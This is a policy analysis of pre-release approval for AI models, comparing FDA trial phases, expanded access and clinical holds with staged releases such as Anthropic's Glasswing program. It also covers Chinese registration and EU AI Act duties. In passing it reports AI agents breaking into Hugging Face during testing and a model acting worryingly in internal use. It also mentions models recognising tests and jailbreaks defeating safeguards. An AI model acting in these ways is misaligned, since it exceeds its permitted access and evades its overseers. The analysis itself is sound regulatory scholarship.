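In *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, concludes that the FDA's approach transfers best to finished AI applications, where someone can check whether a product is safe and does its job. For the underlying general models, the institute sees "potentially intractable challenges" and asks at minimum for clear documentation, including of the training data, so that others can evaluate what they build on top. A company selling a tool that reads X-rays could therefore meet a drug-style standard, but the developer of the general model inside the tool probably could not, even though it also sells that model directly to the public.

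### Benefits to early users: the cyber case

Claude Mythos Preview did have something like a label. Anthropic limited it to cybersecurity, to give defenders a head start on attackers. The benefit of that head start can be written as

$$B = \sum_i \left(q_i^{\text{without}} - q_i^{\text{with}}\right) D_i$$

where $i$ runs over the flaws, $q_i$ is the chance that an attacker exploits flaw $i$ before a fix reaches users, without or with the early-access program, and $D_i$ is the damage that would follow. A flaw that defenders find but never fix adds nothing to $B$, so a count of discoveries can be enormous while the benefit is small.

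#### Flaws found

Anthropic claims that partners in Project Glasswing, its early-access program, found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July (The Hacker News, *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams*, 2026). The number comes from a survey of only some partners. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, but outsiders can't check either figure.

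More of the results from Anthropic's separate scan of open-source software can be checked. By 22 May, Anthropic and the security firms it had hired had reviewed 1,752 flaws that the model rated as serious (high or critical severity). They confirmed 90.6 percent as real but only 62.4 percent as serious. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found a wider gap in September. Among flaws that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent as serious and the maintainers 51.3 percent. The model seems good at finding real flaws but bad at judging their severity.

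Accuracy also depends on human review before a report goes out. In October Anthropic launched a scanner for projects that opt in, which leaves more of this review to maintainers. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, judged that 19 of 34 reports were not vulnerabilities (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*).

#### Flaws patched

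As of May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws Anthropic reported to them. Anthropic expected many more patches soon because the usual 90-day disclosure period had barely begun. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by VulnCheck researcher Garrity, used Anthropic's public ledger to track what followed. VulnCheck sells data on software flaws.

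| Anthropic's open-source ledger | 8 September 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total findings | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Findings with a public entry | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Marked as fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |
| Marked as duplicates | 2 | 1,670 |

The ledger's count of fifteen new fixes in eight weeks is a poor result, but it is almost certainly too low. Anthropic updates the ledger rarely and in batches. Openwall (2026) recorded 97 patched flaws on Anthropic's separate dashboard in May. By early September the dashboard showed 421, while the ledger had only 202. VulnCheck itself found 442 CVE records (entries in the public catalog of software flaws) that it could credit to Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes in the ledger.

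The ledger also omits code that partners own, so the program must have led to far more fixes than the 217 recorded there across all open-source projects. Mozilla alone fixed 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. The figure of 129,000, however, is a count of flaws that partners verified, and a regulator would need to know how many of them the partners repaired.

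#### Time to patch

Anthropic reported in May that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably covers only the flaws that maintainers had already patched. Since 455 of the 530 flaws were still open, the eventual average will be longer, perhaps much longer.

The measured time should also include the wait until users install the fix. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) describes a Linux flaw, reported by an Anthropic researcher, that can let an attacker take full control of some servers without logging in. Linux developers fixed it in mid-October, but on 31 October two major distributors, Ubuntu and Red Hat, still listed their versions as vulnerable. One researcher counted about 2.1 million servers reachable through the affected feature and saw strangers apparently scanning for them.

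A published patch shows attackers where the flaw was. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reports that Google found at least one criminal or state operation that can turn a new patch into a working attack with no human involved. A faster supply of patches could therefore temporarily raise the risk for people who install updates late.

#### Attacks avoided

Prevented attacks can't be observed, so VulnCheck looks at how many flaws attackers have exploited. The count is only 2 of the 442 flaws credited to Anthropic, which VulnCheck takes as a reason to doubt the danger. But the count would also be low if defenders had fixed the flaws in time, which was the purpose of the program.

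The exploitation rate for Anthropic's flaws, 2 out of 442 or 0.45 percent, isn't low by ordinary standards. Hackaday reports that about 200 of roughly 95,000 CVEs in 2026, or 0.2 percent, were on the US government's list of exploited flaws. VulnCheck keeps its own list, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable. Because only two of Anthropic's flaws were exploited, the 95 percent confidence interval for their rate runs from about 0.05 to 1.6 percent, so they could be much less dangerous than average or much more dangerous.

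#### Compared with what?

All these counts need a comparison group, and the obvious ones are weak. Mozilla found more than ten times as many flaws in Firefox 150 with Mythos Preview as it had in Firefox 148 with an older public model, but it may also have searched harder the second time. Microsoft, a Glasswing partner, went from about 100 fixes a month in 2025 to more than 1,400 in October 2026. Hackaday reports that Microsoft credits AI bug-hunting for the increase, but strong models were on general sale by October, so the increase can't be attributed to early access.

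Other people find the same flaws. The developers of OpenSSH, a program for secure remote login, have several times seen another researcher independently find a bug that AI tools had already identified. Over ten days in October, OpenAI scanned the Linux kernel with an unreleased model and reproduced 1,700 candidate bugs. Other contributors patched more than 100 similar bugs in the same period. If someone else would have found a flaw a month later, early access gave defenders one extra month.

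In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic cites outside tests in Mythos's favor, including UK AISI's finding that it was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks. Those tests measure how well a model attacks systems more than how well it finds flaws, so they don't settle the dispute. Anthropic also reported that customers using a public model, Claude Opus 4.7, had patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. It explains that these companies were repairing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. If so, the number of people available to make repairs may matter more than which model finds the flaws.

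A fairer test would give the restricted model and the best public one the same code, budget and reviewers. The reviewers would count the confirmed flaws that only the restricted model found, then track how long other researchers took to find them. Anthropic and its partners could run this test, but they have little reason to publish a disappointing result, and the partners don't want to advertise unfixed flaws. A regulator would probably have to demand the data in confidence.

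Early access very likely helped partners find many more flaws, based on the published evidence, and it helped at least some of them fix more. It is unknown how much safer this made anyone. A good result for partners would also not account for burdens on people who never joined the program. For example, several open-source maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up with its reports.

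### Treating the safeguards as the product

Safeguards do have an intended use, which is to block misuse, so a regulator can ask whether they work. Most of the evidence would come from the adversarial tests that developers and government bodies already run. The standard would need to cover both the share of misuse attempts that are blocked and the share of legitimate requests that get through, because a model that refuses everything blocks all misuse.

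Anthropic's test of its access tiers shows how the two conflict. The company gave Claude Opus 5.5 a set of 50 cyber tasks. The safeguards blocked every task at the first prompt for ordinary customers. They blocked 46 for approved defenders and none for approved "red teams", who attack systems with the owner's permission. With red-team access, the model completed 34 tasks, as many as it did with no safeguards. The test doesn't show how many of the 46 blocked tasks a defender would have needed, or whether an attacker could have got the same help by rewording the request.

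Requiring effective safeguards before wide release would be useful, but this is really a safety requirement, and a model that helped nobody could meet it. It also works poorly for open-weight models, since users can remove the refusals.

### Should the law ask about benefits at all?

A legislature could drop the efficacy standard and require only that a model's expected harm stay below a limit. Most products reach the market on roughly these terms. A lamp maker has to keep the lamp from catching fire, and customers decide whether it gives enough light.

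Opponents of licensing fear that officials would judge new technology badly. AI Now's report quotes an essay by Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, who call an FDA for algorithms a recipe for "technological stagnation". The case for leaving judgment to customers is strong when the question is usefulness. A programmer can see in a minute whether code runs, and a company can try two models on its own work and switch next month if the other is better. An official would have to predict uses that nobody has thought of yet. Peltzman assumed that buyers learn from experience, which was doubtful for doctors but is much more plausible for people buying access to a model.

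It is less plausible when the user can't recognize a bad answer, as with medical advice or therapy. AI Now raises a further problem by distinguishing an AI system's users, the organizations that buy it, from its subjects, the people they use it on. An employer may be happy with a program that screens job applicants cheaply, but the applicants didn't choose it and can't cancel it. The open-source maintainers who asked Anthropic to slow down are in a similar position, since they have to deal with reports from a model that someone else ran on their code.

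AI Now's main argument for learning from the efficacy rule is that regulators must weigh AI's benefits against its unavoidable risk of harm, but good evidence of the benefits is missing. It wants developers to explain what problem a system addresses and what society gains from it beyond profit or growth. The institute takes no position on whether AI needs a new agency, but it argues that the FDA's demands made drug companies produce knowledge they would not otherwise have produced. This argument applies well to Glasswing, where a legal duty to report fixes would have settled a question that remained open after seven months of voluntary publication.

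Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies modern AI, has gone further. He said on a podcast in October 2026 that companies should have to convince a federal regulator that a model is safe, as drug companies must convince the FDA, according to Entrepreneur's *He Helped Create Modern AI*. In a Guardian interview, which Libnanews dates to 3 November, he said companies should also have to show benefits. Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'* quotes him as wanting companies to give an independent authority "very good statistical evidence" that a model "does more good than harm" before release. He cited thalidomide to argue that releasing a product and suing afterwards is the wrong order.

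Hinton is right that lawsuits come too late for the worst harms. But thalidomide did work as a sedative, so it mainly supports his demand for evidence about harm. His test is also harder to meet than the FDA's, which weighs benefits and risks for one stated use. A general-purpose model's benefits are spread across countless small gains, while much of the feared harm is one rare disaster. Suppose trials showed that a model was worth $20 billion a year to its users. A 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a $20 trillion catastrophe would cancel the whole gain, while a 1 in 10,000 chance would leave $18 billion. No trial could distinguish those two probabilities, so the decision would depend on expert judgment about the disaster, even if the benefits were well measured.

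A regulator that considered only harm would still need part of that sum, because someone has to set the limit on harm, and people accept more risk from things they find useful. For wide release, a legislature could set a fixed limit and let customers judge whether the model is useful. This works less well for early access, because the chosen users often get a version with fewer safeguards, and the reason for taking that risk is the good they are supposed to do with it.

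## Could early access be run like a clinical investigation?

American drug law lets a company give a drug to people before proving that it is safe and effective, because most of the proof has to come from people taking it. The company must first ask for an investigational exemption from the ban on shipping unapproved drugs. The FDA calls this request an investigational new drug application, or IND.

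Like drug law, an AI law could forbid wide release without strong evidence but allow early access on weaker evidence, provided the developer uses early access to collect the rest. Drug law has good rules for running such a stage, but it is a poor guide to how much can be inferred from an early release without incidents, because a model's later users include people trying to make it do harm.

### The rules for testing an unapproved drug

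According to FDA's *Step 3*, the agency's public guide to clinical research, an IND contains data from animal studies, information about manufacturing, results from any earlier use in people, and a protocol, or study plan, for each trial. The protocol states who may take part, the number of participants, the dose, whether there will be a control group, and how the researchers will analyze the results. A team that includes a doctor, a statistician, a pharmacologist and a chemist reviews the application.

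The company then waits 30 days. Under FDA's *21 C.F.R. Subpart C—Administrative Actions*, the IND takes effect after that wait unless the agency imposes a clinical hold, an order to delay or suspend a trial. The agency can also let the trial start sooner. FDA regulations bar investigators from giving the drug to anyone before the IND takes effect.

This is clearance by default, which Congress abolished for drug sales in 1962. It is less dangerous for trials, since few people take the drug, the FDA can stop the trial later, and the company still needs approval before it can sell the drug. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposed AI framework with a similar deadline, under which a developer could release its model if CAISI did not finish evaluating it in time. But CAISI could not block the release even if it finished, so the framework would copy the FDA's deadline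 without the FDA's power to block a trial.

Participants in a clinical trial normally have to give informed consent, and an ethics committee reviews the plan. The FDA allows exceptions to the consent rule, but *21 C.F.R. Subpart B—Investigational New Drug Application (IND)* requires the company to submit a separate IND and get the agency's written authorization before the trial begins.

Trials usually go through the phases below. The numbers are the FDA's typical figures.

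| Phase | Participants | Length | What researchers mainly learn | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Several months | How much the body tolerates, and immediate side effects | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | More about side effects, and how to design a larger trial | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | Whether the drug helps, and less common side effects | 25–30% |
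| 4 | Several thousand patients | After approval | Safety in ordinary use | Not applicable |

Multiplying the percentages shows that only 6 or 7 of every 100 drugs that enter Phase 1 get through Phase 3. Allowing so many unsuccessful drugs into Phase 1 is tolerable because only small groups have taken them. Limited releases of AI models have not filtered out products in this way so far. The limited phases of GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra both ended in a broad launch within two weeks. If almost every limited release leads to a broad one on schedule, limited release is closer to a launch plan than to a trial.

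#### Stopping a trial

The FDA's *IND Application Procedures* lists the grounds for a clinical hold, including an unreasonable and significant risk to participants, unqualified investigators, misleading information for investigators, and too little information to judge the risks. In Phases 2 and 3, the FDA can also stop a trial whose plan is clearly too weak to meet its objectives, since such a trial would expose people to risk without producing useful knowledge.

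During a hold, the company may not recruit new participants, and patients already in the trial normally stop taking the drug, though the FDA lets them continue if stopping would endanger them. The agency tries to settle the problem with the company before ordering a hold, unless patients face immediate and serious risk. It must explain the hold in writing within 30 days and has another 30 days to review the company's complete response. A company that disagrees can use a formal dispute procedure. Holds are rare because the FDA more often comments on a trial's design and lets it proceed.

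### Treatment before approval

Expanded access, also called compassionate use, lets patients who can't wait for approval or join a trial take an investigational drug as treatment. The FDA's *Expanded Access* requires a serious or immediately life-threatening condition, no satisfactory alternative, and a potential benefit that justifies the risk. FDA regulations also require that the treatment not interfere with trials that could support the drug's approval. The FDA allows the vast majority of requests.

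The main aim of expanded access, according to FDA guidance, is to diagnose, monitor or treat the patient rather than to obtain the kind of information that trials produce. By that definition, Project Glasswing was closer to expanded access than to a trial, because its aim was to give defenders a head start. That aim was legitimate, but a program designed to help its users doesn't automatically produce evidence about anyone else.

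The rule against interfering with trials would also be useful for AI. If a developer gave a model to every large operator of critical software, researchers would have no similar companies without it for comparison, and could hardly measure how much it had helped. A regulator could ask the developer to admit applicants in random order, some a few weeks later than others. Those still waiting would serve as the comparison group, and the delay would disadvantage them only modestly.

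Emergency use authorization is a separate route that can reach far more people. FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization of Medical Products and Related Authorities* (2017) sets out the procedure. The Secretary of Health and Human Services first declares that circumstances justify emergency use, based on a finding about a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threat. The FDA can then authorize an unapproved product if it concludes that:

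- The threat can cause a serious or life-threatening disease.
- It is reasonable to believe that the product "may be effective", which takes less evidence than approval does.
- The known and potential benefits outweigh the known and potential risks.
- There is no adequate, approved and available alternative.

The authorization ends when the declaration does. The government still issues these declarations. FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization* records one from August 2025 about New World screwworm, a parasitic fly.

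Parasidis, Berman and Zettler (2021) counted more than 400 emergency authorizations for COVID-19 products in about 13 months. The products ranged from ventilators to vaccines, and the kinds of evidence supporting them varied. The evidence was sometimes strong even though the legal standard was low. The FDA (2021) stated that every COVID-19 vaccine it had authorized far exceeded the 50 percent efficacy it had recommended.

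An AI law could have an emergency route for cases where attackers are about to get a dangerous ability and defenders need it first. Anthropic made roughly this argument for Mythos Preview. But in a competitive industry nearly every developer could say the same about its newest model, and the 400 authorizations show how large an exception can become. The drug procedure limits abuse by requiring an official, not the applicant, to declare the emergency, and by ending the permission when the emergency ends.

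### From trial phases to access stages

*Safe before sale* (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2023) is the most detailed comparison between FDA procedures and general-purpose AI. The British study draws on published research and interviews with 20 experts. It argues that a gate works best after a risk arises but before it spreads beyond control, when a regulator can see the risk and still contain it. For AI, the institute proposes a gate just before a model becomes widely available, where the developer would have to submit the results of internal and outside audits, red-teaming and supervised trials.

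The study describes three possible counterparts to clinical trials. In a sandbox, a small number of people use the model in real but controlled conditions while a regulator watches. Under structured access, the developer limits who can use the model until it has shown that wider use is safe. In a staged release, a small group such as vetted researchers gets the model first, so that the whole population doesn't serve as the test group. The institute points to gene editing, where the FDA has initially allowed only small, narrow experiments because the technology has many possible uses and unclear risks.

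The Ada Lovelace Institute acknowledges that AI lacks the benchmarks that such a gate would need. It suggests starting with exploratory evidence and duties to disclose information, then tightening the requirements as the regulator learns. The FDA developed much of its expertise this way. But until the standards existed, a regulator would have to judge models case by case, which would create the kind of uncertainty that developers complained about in the summer of 2026. A law could reduce that uncertainty by requiring the regulator to publish its reasons for each decision.

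*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a second gate much earlier. It is a plan for approval regulation that borrows mainly from the way the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft designs. It would apply to models that a developer plans to train with more than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations. The developer would go through these steps:

1. Before training, it applies for a Training Authorization. It gives the regulator the model's design, a timetable and an estimate of how the model's abilities will develop, and the regulator verifies its safety and security measures.
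2. During training, the regulator writes a list of requirements for deployment, called the Certification Basis, and the developer plans experiments to show that the model meets each one.
3. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
4. If the model passes, the regulator issues a deployment card that sets the conditions of lawful use.

The FDA has no equivalent of the training gate because a new compound in a laboratory poses little threat. A trained model can be dangerous before any customer has access, because someone could steal it or the developer could use it irresponsibly. *Certified Safe* also recommends estimating a model's abilities at checkpoints during training to check whether they are developing as expected. It concedes that a first law might include only the gate before deployment and add the training gate later, as models become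 more attractive to thieves.

Neither of the two main gates in *Certified Safe* is designed specifically for early access, but a deployment card could limit lawful use to 50 named organizations. *Safety standards*, a forum post about AI regulation, describes a simple kind of rule for early access, under which a developer may not let more than a set number of people use a system until it meets a condition. The condition might be a waiting period, a safety argument that a regulator accepts, or a round of red-teaming.

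The table matches the main parts of a drug investigation with a staged release.

| Drug investigation | Staged AI release | How well the comparison works |
|---|---|---|
| Animal and laboratory tests | Capability and conduct tests before outside use | Partly; a model may recognize a test or act outside it |
| Protocol | A plan stating what early use should establish | Well |
| Qualified investigators | Vetted partners with secure accounts | Fairly well, though partners have their own aims |
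| Informed consent | Contracts with partners | Badly; much of the possible harm falls on others |
| Phases 1 to 3 | A few dozen organizations, then thousands of users | Well for ordinary use, badly for attacks |
| Reports of side effects | Usage logs and incident reports | Potentially better than in medicine |
| Clinical hold | Suspension of access | Well for a hosted model, not at all for a stolen copy |
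| Phase 4 | Monitoring after wide release | Well for a hosted model |

Monitoring is the strongest part of the comparison. A drug company often learns about a side effect only if a patient mentions it and a doctor reports it. The developer of a hosted model can log every request and, when it discovers a new problem, search the logs for earlier cases. It can also stop a release within hours, whereas Merrell took months to recall its thalidomide.

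### Where the comparison breaks down

#### Outsiders cannot consent

The person who takes an investigational drug bears most of the risk, and investigators must normally get that person's consent. The 50 organizations in an early-access program also agree to take part. But if someone steals a login from one of them and uses the model to attack a hospital, the patients who suffer haven't agreed to the risk and probably don't know that the program exists.

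The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests that citizen panels could have a say in approving models, much as patient representatives advise the FDA. Such a panel could object to a badly run program, but it couldn't consent on behalf of everyone affected. The FDA's rule for trials without consent is a better starting point. If the main risk falls on people who haven't agreed to it, the developer should need a regulator's written permission and should not be able to proceed just because a deadline has passed.

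#### The first users are inside the company

AI developers usually start using a new model internally before they give any partner access. A permit that took effect only when the first outside user got access would therefore have come too late to cover Mythos Preview's most worrying behavior.

Even testing an AI model can cause harm. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face at roughly the stage when a drug company would still be running animal studies. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, approval before sale works for medical products partly because the routes to harm are well understood and all begin with distribution to consumers. Some of the harms from AI models can begin before distribution. The institute proposed requiring the main approval before wide availability, but the incidents of 2026 are a strong argument for adding rules on internal use.

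These rules would be hard to enforce. *Certified Safe* warns that a developer could secretly use a model internally or report false test results. Selling an unapproved drug leaves evidence with pharmacists and patients, but using an unapproved model internally may leave none outside the company. Inspectors would need access to the developer's systems, and employees who report violations would need legal protection.

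#### Copies can leak

A clinical hold works because the company controls the supply and patients use up the tablets they already have. Stolen model weights don't run out, and a thief can keep using them after the developer has suspended every account. After a theft, the number of lawful users no longer limits the number of people at risk.

The security of the weights is therefore part of the safety evidence, even for a program with very few users. The number of partners matters less than whether any of them holds a copy of the weights. Giving fifty organizations access through the developer's servers is safer in this respect than letting two run the model on their own machines.

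#### Versions change

Patients in a Phase 3 trial normally take the same pill that the company will sell, but an AI developer may retrain a model, change its instructions or replace a classifier several times during a single early-access program. If partners have a version with fewer safeguards, their experience also provides almost no evidence about the safeguards in the public version.

The FDA partly addresses this problem for medical software by letting a company include a change control plan in its application, as the Ada Lovelace Institute explains. The plan describes future modifications that the company may make without a new approval, although a new use still needs one. An AI permit could similarly let a developer tighten a classifier at any time but require new tests whenever the developer retrains the model or loosens a safeguard. Developers would need to keep exact records of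 each version. One violation that *Certified Safe* considers is deploying a different model from the one the regulator approved.

### What an incident-free release proves

Suppose that a developer gives a model to 50 organizations, then to 5,000, and finally to 100 million users. For simplicity, count each organization as one user. Nothing goes wrong in the first two stages. If each user independently has a probability $r$ of causing a serious incident, the probability that $n$ users cause none is $(1-r)^n$. Setting this probability to 5 percent gives the 95 percent upper bound on $r$, by the same rule of thumb that applies to clean test results:

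$$(1-r)^n = 0.05 \quad \Rightarrow \quad r = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A higher rate would have produced at least one incident more than 95 percent of the time.

| Stage completed without an incident | Upper bound on the rate per user | Incidents that this rate would produce at the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| 50 organizations | About 6% | 300 among 5,000 |
| 5,000 organizations | About 0.06% | 60,000 among 100 million |

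Finding no incidents among 5,000 organizations can't rule out 60,000 incidents after wide release, though the true number could well be zero. To reduce that upper limit to one, the developer would need about 300 million users without an incident, three times as many as it plans to serve.

Drug trials have the same weakness. A trial with 3,000 participants has only a 26 percent chance of including at least one case of a side effect that affects 1 patient in 10,000. The FDA accepts this and keeps collecting reports after approval. If a million people take the drug, about 100 of them will have the side effect, and doctors can at least identify and treat most of them.

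#### The size of the steps

If one stage has $n$ users and the next has $N$, a clean record in the first leaves room for about $3N/n$ incidents in the second. That number depends on how many times larger the next stage is. Going from 50 to 5,000 users is a 100-fold increase, and going from 5,000 to 100 million is a 20,000-fold increase. If the developer never increased the number of users more than tenfold, a clean stage would leave room for at most about 30 incidents in the next.

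After 5,000 users, the developer would pause at 50,000, 500,000, 5 million and 50 million before reaching 100 million. Two weeks at each additional level would delay wide release by eight weeks. That delay could be worthwhile for catching moderate harms that show up quickly. It is not enough for harms where a single case would be a disaster, and it helps little if incidents take months to come to light.

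Continuous monitoring also helps, because a developer that notices the third of 60,000 incidents can prevent many of the rest. This again works only when incidents are visible and no single incident does irreversible damage.

#### Hidden and related incidents

"No incident" means that nobody detected one. If monitoring catches only half of serious incidents, the upper bounds double, and detecting none in the second stage would still be consistent with up to 120,000 in the third.

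A developer might reply that 50 organizations contain far more than 50 users. If each has 200 employees using the model, the first stage covers 10,000 people, and $3/n$ gives an upper bound of 0.03 percent instead of 6 percent. But colleagues share a security team, the same software and often the same instructions for the model, so their results are not independent. Statisticians make a rough correction by calculating an effective sample size:

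$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here $m$ is the number of people in each organization and $\rho$ is the correlation between colleagues' results. With 200 people per organization and a correlation of 0.1, the 10,000 employees provide about as much information as 480 independent users, and the upper bound is about 0.6 percent. A regulator would have to ask how varied the early users are as well as how many there are.

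### Vetted users and attackers

All of these upper bounds assume that later users resemble earlier ones, which is false if the developer has screened the early users and then opens the model to everyone. The rate of incidents among the public is

$$r_{\text{public}} = (1-a)\,r_{\text{ordinary}} + a\,r_{\text{attacker}}$$

where $a$ is the share of users who try to cause harm. Early access to vetted organizations tells the developer about $r_{\text{ordinary}}$. It contains almost no information about $r_{\text{attacker}}$, because the developer has tried to exclude attackers.

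Suppose that ordinary users never cause an incident, that 1 in 500 members of the public tries to misuse the model, and that half of them succeed. The third stage then has 200,000 attackers and 100,000 incidents. This is well above the estimated upper limit of 60,000, even though the early stages had no incidents. Extending early access to another 5 million vetted users wouldn't have corrected the estimate.

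Drug trials have a milder form of this problem, since the patients who join them can differ from those who take the drug later. But some AI users, unlike patients, look for ways to make the product harm others and publish instructions. Once one person shares a working jailbreak, thousands of others can use it the same day, so successful attacks come in clusters. According to the Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before deployment*, users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its public release despite earlier testing. Fable 5's jailbreak came to light within three days.

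The only way to learn about attackers before wide release is to have people attack the model deliberately. They should use ordinary accounts and attack the version the public will get, with the same safeguards. If 300 skilled testers each spend a week on it and all fail, the 95 percent upper bound on the success rate is about 1 percent for attackers with similar skills and time. At that rate, 200,000 attackers could still produce about 2,000 successes, and one would be enough for others to repeat the attack if the attacker published the method.

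For attacks that are easy to copy, the effort needed to find the first jailbreak is a better measure than the success rate. The developer also needs to know how quickly it can notice and block a jailbreak. It can test this by asking some testers to use one without telling the monitoring team.

### What a first-stage permit could require

A permit for early access should ask for things that a developer can know or control before the program begins:

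- **Users.** The developer names the organizations, explains why each needs the model, and checks how they protect their accounts.
- **Earlier evidence.** It reports capability tests with the safeguards removed, tests of the model's own conduct, and every serious incident from internal use.
- **A protocol.** It states what it wants to learn, how it will measure the result and which findings would stop the program.
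- **Monitoring.** It logs use, reports serious incidents and near misses within days, and keeps enough data for outside reviewers to check its account.
- **Control.** It shows that it can cut off any user quickly and that the weights are secure.
- **Changes.** It lists the modifications that it may make without new tests.

The protocol matters most, since without one early access can become a way to introduce a product to customers, which is largely what Merrell's "investigation" of thalidomide was. A regulator could adopt the FDA's power to stop a trial that can't meet its own objectives, and its idea of staggered dosing. The FDA may hold a trial if a drug could cause an unpredictable acute reaction and the investigators plan to treat everyone at once. An AI developer could give the model to five organizations in the first week and to the other 45 only if nothing goes wrong.

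When the early version has its normal safeguards, it would be reasonable to let access begin after 30 days unless the agency objects. For a version with reduced safeguards and strong hacking capabilities, requiring written permission would be better because outsiders carry much of the risk. But an understaffed agency might not answer, and defenders would lose time waiting. The law could give the agency a short deadline to decide and let the developer go to court if the agency misses it, with the release on hold in the meantime.

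The regulator would need the equivalent of a clinical hold, with written reasons and a date for its answer. It should explain a hold faster than the FDA, which has up to 30 days, because Anthropic's entire suspension in June lasted 18 days. A few days would be enough to write a short statement of what the model did, which condition it violated and what evidence would restore access. The regulator could withhold technical details from the public if they would help attackers.

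The first permit should require the developer to start collecting proof that the safeguards can withstand public use. The developer doesn't have that proof yet, so the permit should not depend on it. While partners use their version, hired attackers can try to break the safeguards on the public one. The second decision would then depend on separate records of partners' ordinary use and of the deliberate attacks.

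Some problems would still appear only after wide release. Other companies will build products on the model and connect it to systems its developer never tested. Users will ask for things no partner thought of. Many copies may affect one another in ways that a small early-access program can't reproduce. The Ada Lovelace Institute notes that the FDA allows more uncertainty at the time of sale for medical software than for drugs, and monitors the software continuously afterwards. A regulator could treat a hosted model the same way, by issuing a wide-release permit that it can suspend and that limits how fast the number of users may grow. It would not have this option with open weights, so all the evidence would have to exist before the first download.

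## Which laws and bills make evidence a condition of release?

As of early December 2026, no US federal law required an AI developer to prove anything to a regulator before releasing a model. China requires public chatbots to pass a security assessment, and the European Union requires developers of the most capable models to report on their risks. Several proposals in Congress would go further, including one that would require government approval before release.

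These schemes differ mainly in what triggers a review, who does the testing, what standard applies, what happens if the review runs late, and whether the rules cover early access and internal use.

### China: registration before public launch

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023, require a company to complete a security assessment and register with the government if its service can influence public opinion or mobilize people. Nearly every general chatbot fits that description. Provincial offices of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, review the company's registration file and test the service before passing the case to the national office.

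The company tests the service itself or hires someone to do it. China's cybersecurity standards committee published detailed requirements in February 2024, and a national standard has since taken over from them. The 2024 document included these tests:

- The company writes at least 2,000 questions covering 31 listed risks. When it puts a random sample of at least 1,000 to the service, at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable.
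- The service must refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of questions that it ought to refuse.
- It may refuse no more than 5 percent of a sample of questions that it ought to answer.

The limit on refusals is sensible because without it a company could pass by making its service refuse almost everything. The EU has set no numerical pass marks like these, and American officials had none to apply when they suspended Fable 5. But the 31 risks mostly concern political content, discrimination, commercial misconduct and personal rights, so a model could pass and still be very good at breaking into computers. A service that gives 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000 also passes, so the test is of little use for harms where a single failure would be disastrous.

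China's regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024 and more than 600 by November 2025. It registered 238 in 2024 alone, or about 20 a month. That is a lot for a scheme with real testing, though provincial offices can share the work and many of the services run on another company's model.

No provision lets a company launch to the public without clearance because the regulator is slow. Baidu, for example, limited its chatbot Ernie Bot to invited users from March 2023 and opened it to everyone on 31 August, after regulators had cleared it. The measures exempt organizations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. Internal use therefore needs no registration, and an early-access program limited to selected businesses probably doesn't either.

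### The European Union: reports without permission

The EU's AI Act places special duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model is presumed to have such risk if its training used more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will, which can be well before the model is finished. Since 2 August 2025, the Act has required these developers to evaluate their models, including with adversarial tests, to assess and reduce the risks, to report serious incidents and to protect the models from theft. The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties a year later.

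The Act describes the duties in only a few lines. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, fills in the details, and developers can follow it to show that they comply with the Act. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Before placing a model on the market, a company that has signed that chapter should:

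- Identify the model's systemic risks, always considering four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over the model; and harmful manipulation.
- Test for those risks, in most cases with independent outside evaluators as well as its own staff.
- Compare the results with risk levels that it has defined in advance, and go ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable.
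- Send a report with its reasoning to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

A developer can submit the full report up to 15 business days late if it promptly sends an interim version and the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith. GPT-6 Astra went from a few selected organizations to OpenAI's general API in about a week. In a similar launch, the public could have the model before the regulator had the full report.

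The EU scheme differs from approval regulation because the developer must send the report but doesn't have to wait for an answer, and silence from the AI Office has no legal effect. The developer also decides whether the risk is acceptable, using levels it chose itself. The Commission can intervene later by demanding information, running its own evaluation, or requiring the developer to restrict or recall the model. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These are strong powers, but the Commission must justify using them, whereas a drug company must persuade the FDA to approve its product. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes signs of an emerging consensus on this softer approach, in which developers write, follow and publish their own safety frameworks.

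The EU AI Act probably covers early access. It applies when a developer supplies a model for use in the EU as part of a commercial activity, whether or not customers pay, and it sets no minimum number of customers. A single European company in a program like Project Glasswing could be enough for the Act to apply. The Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, so it does much less to address harm from internal use.

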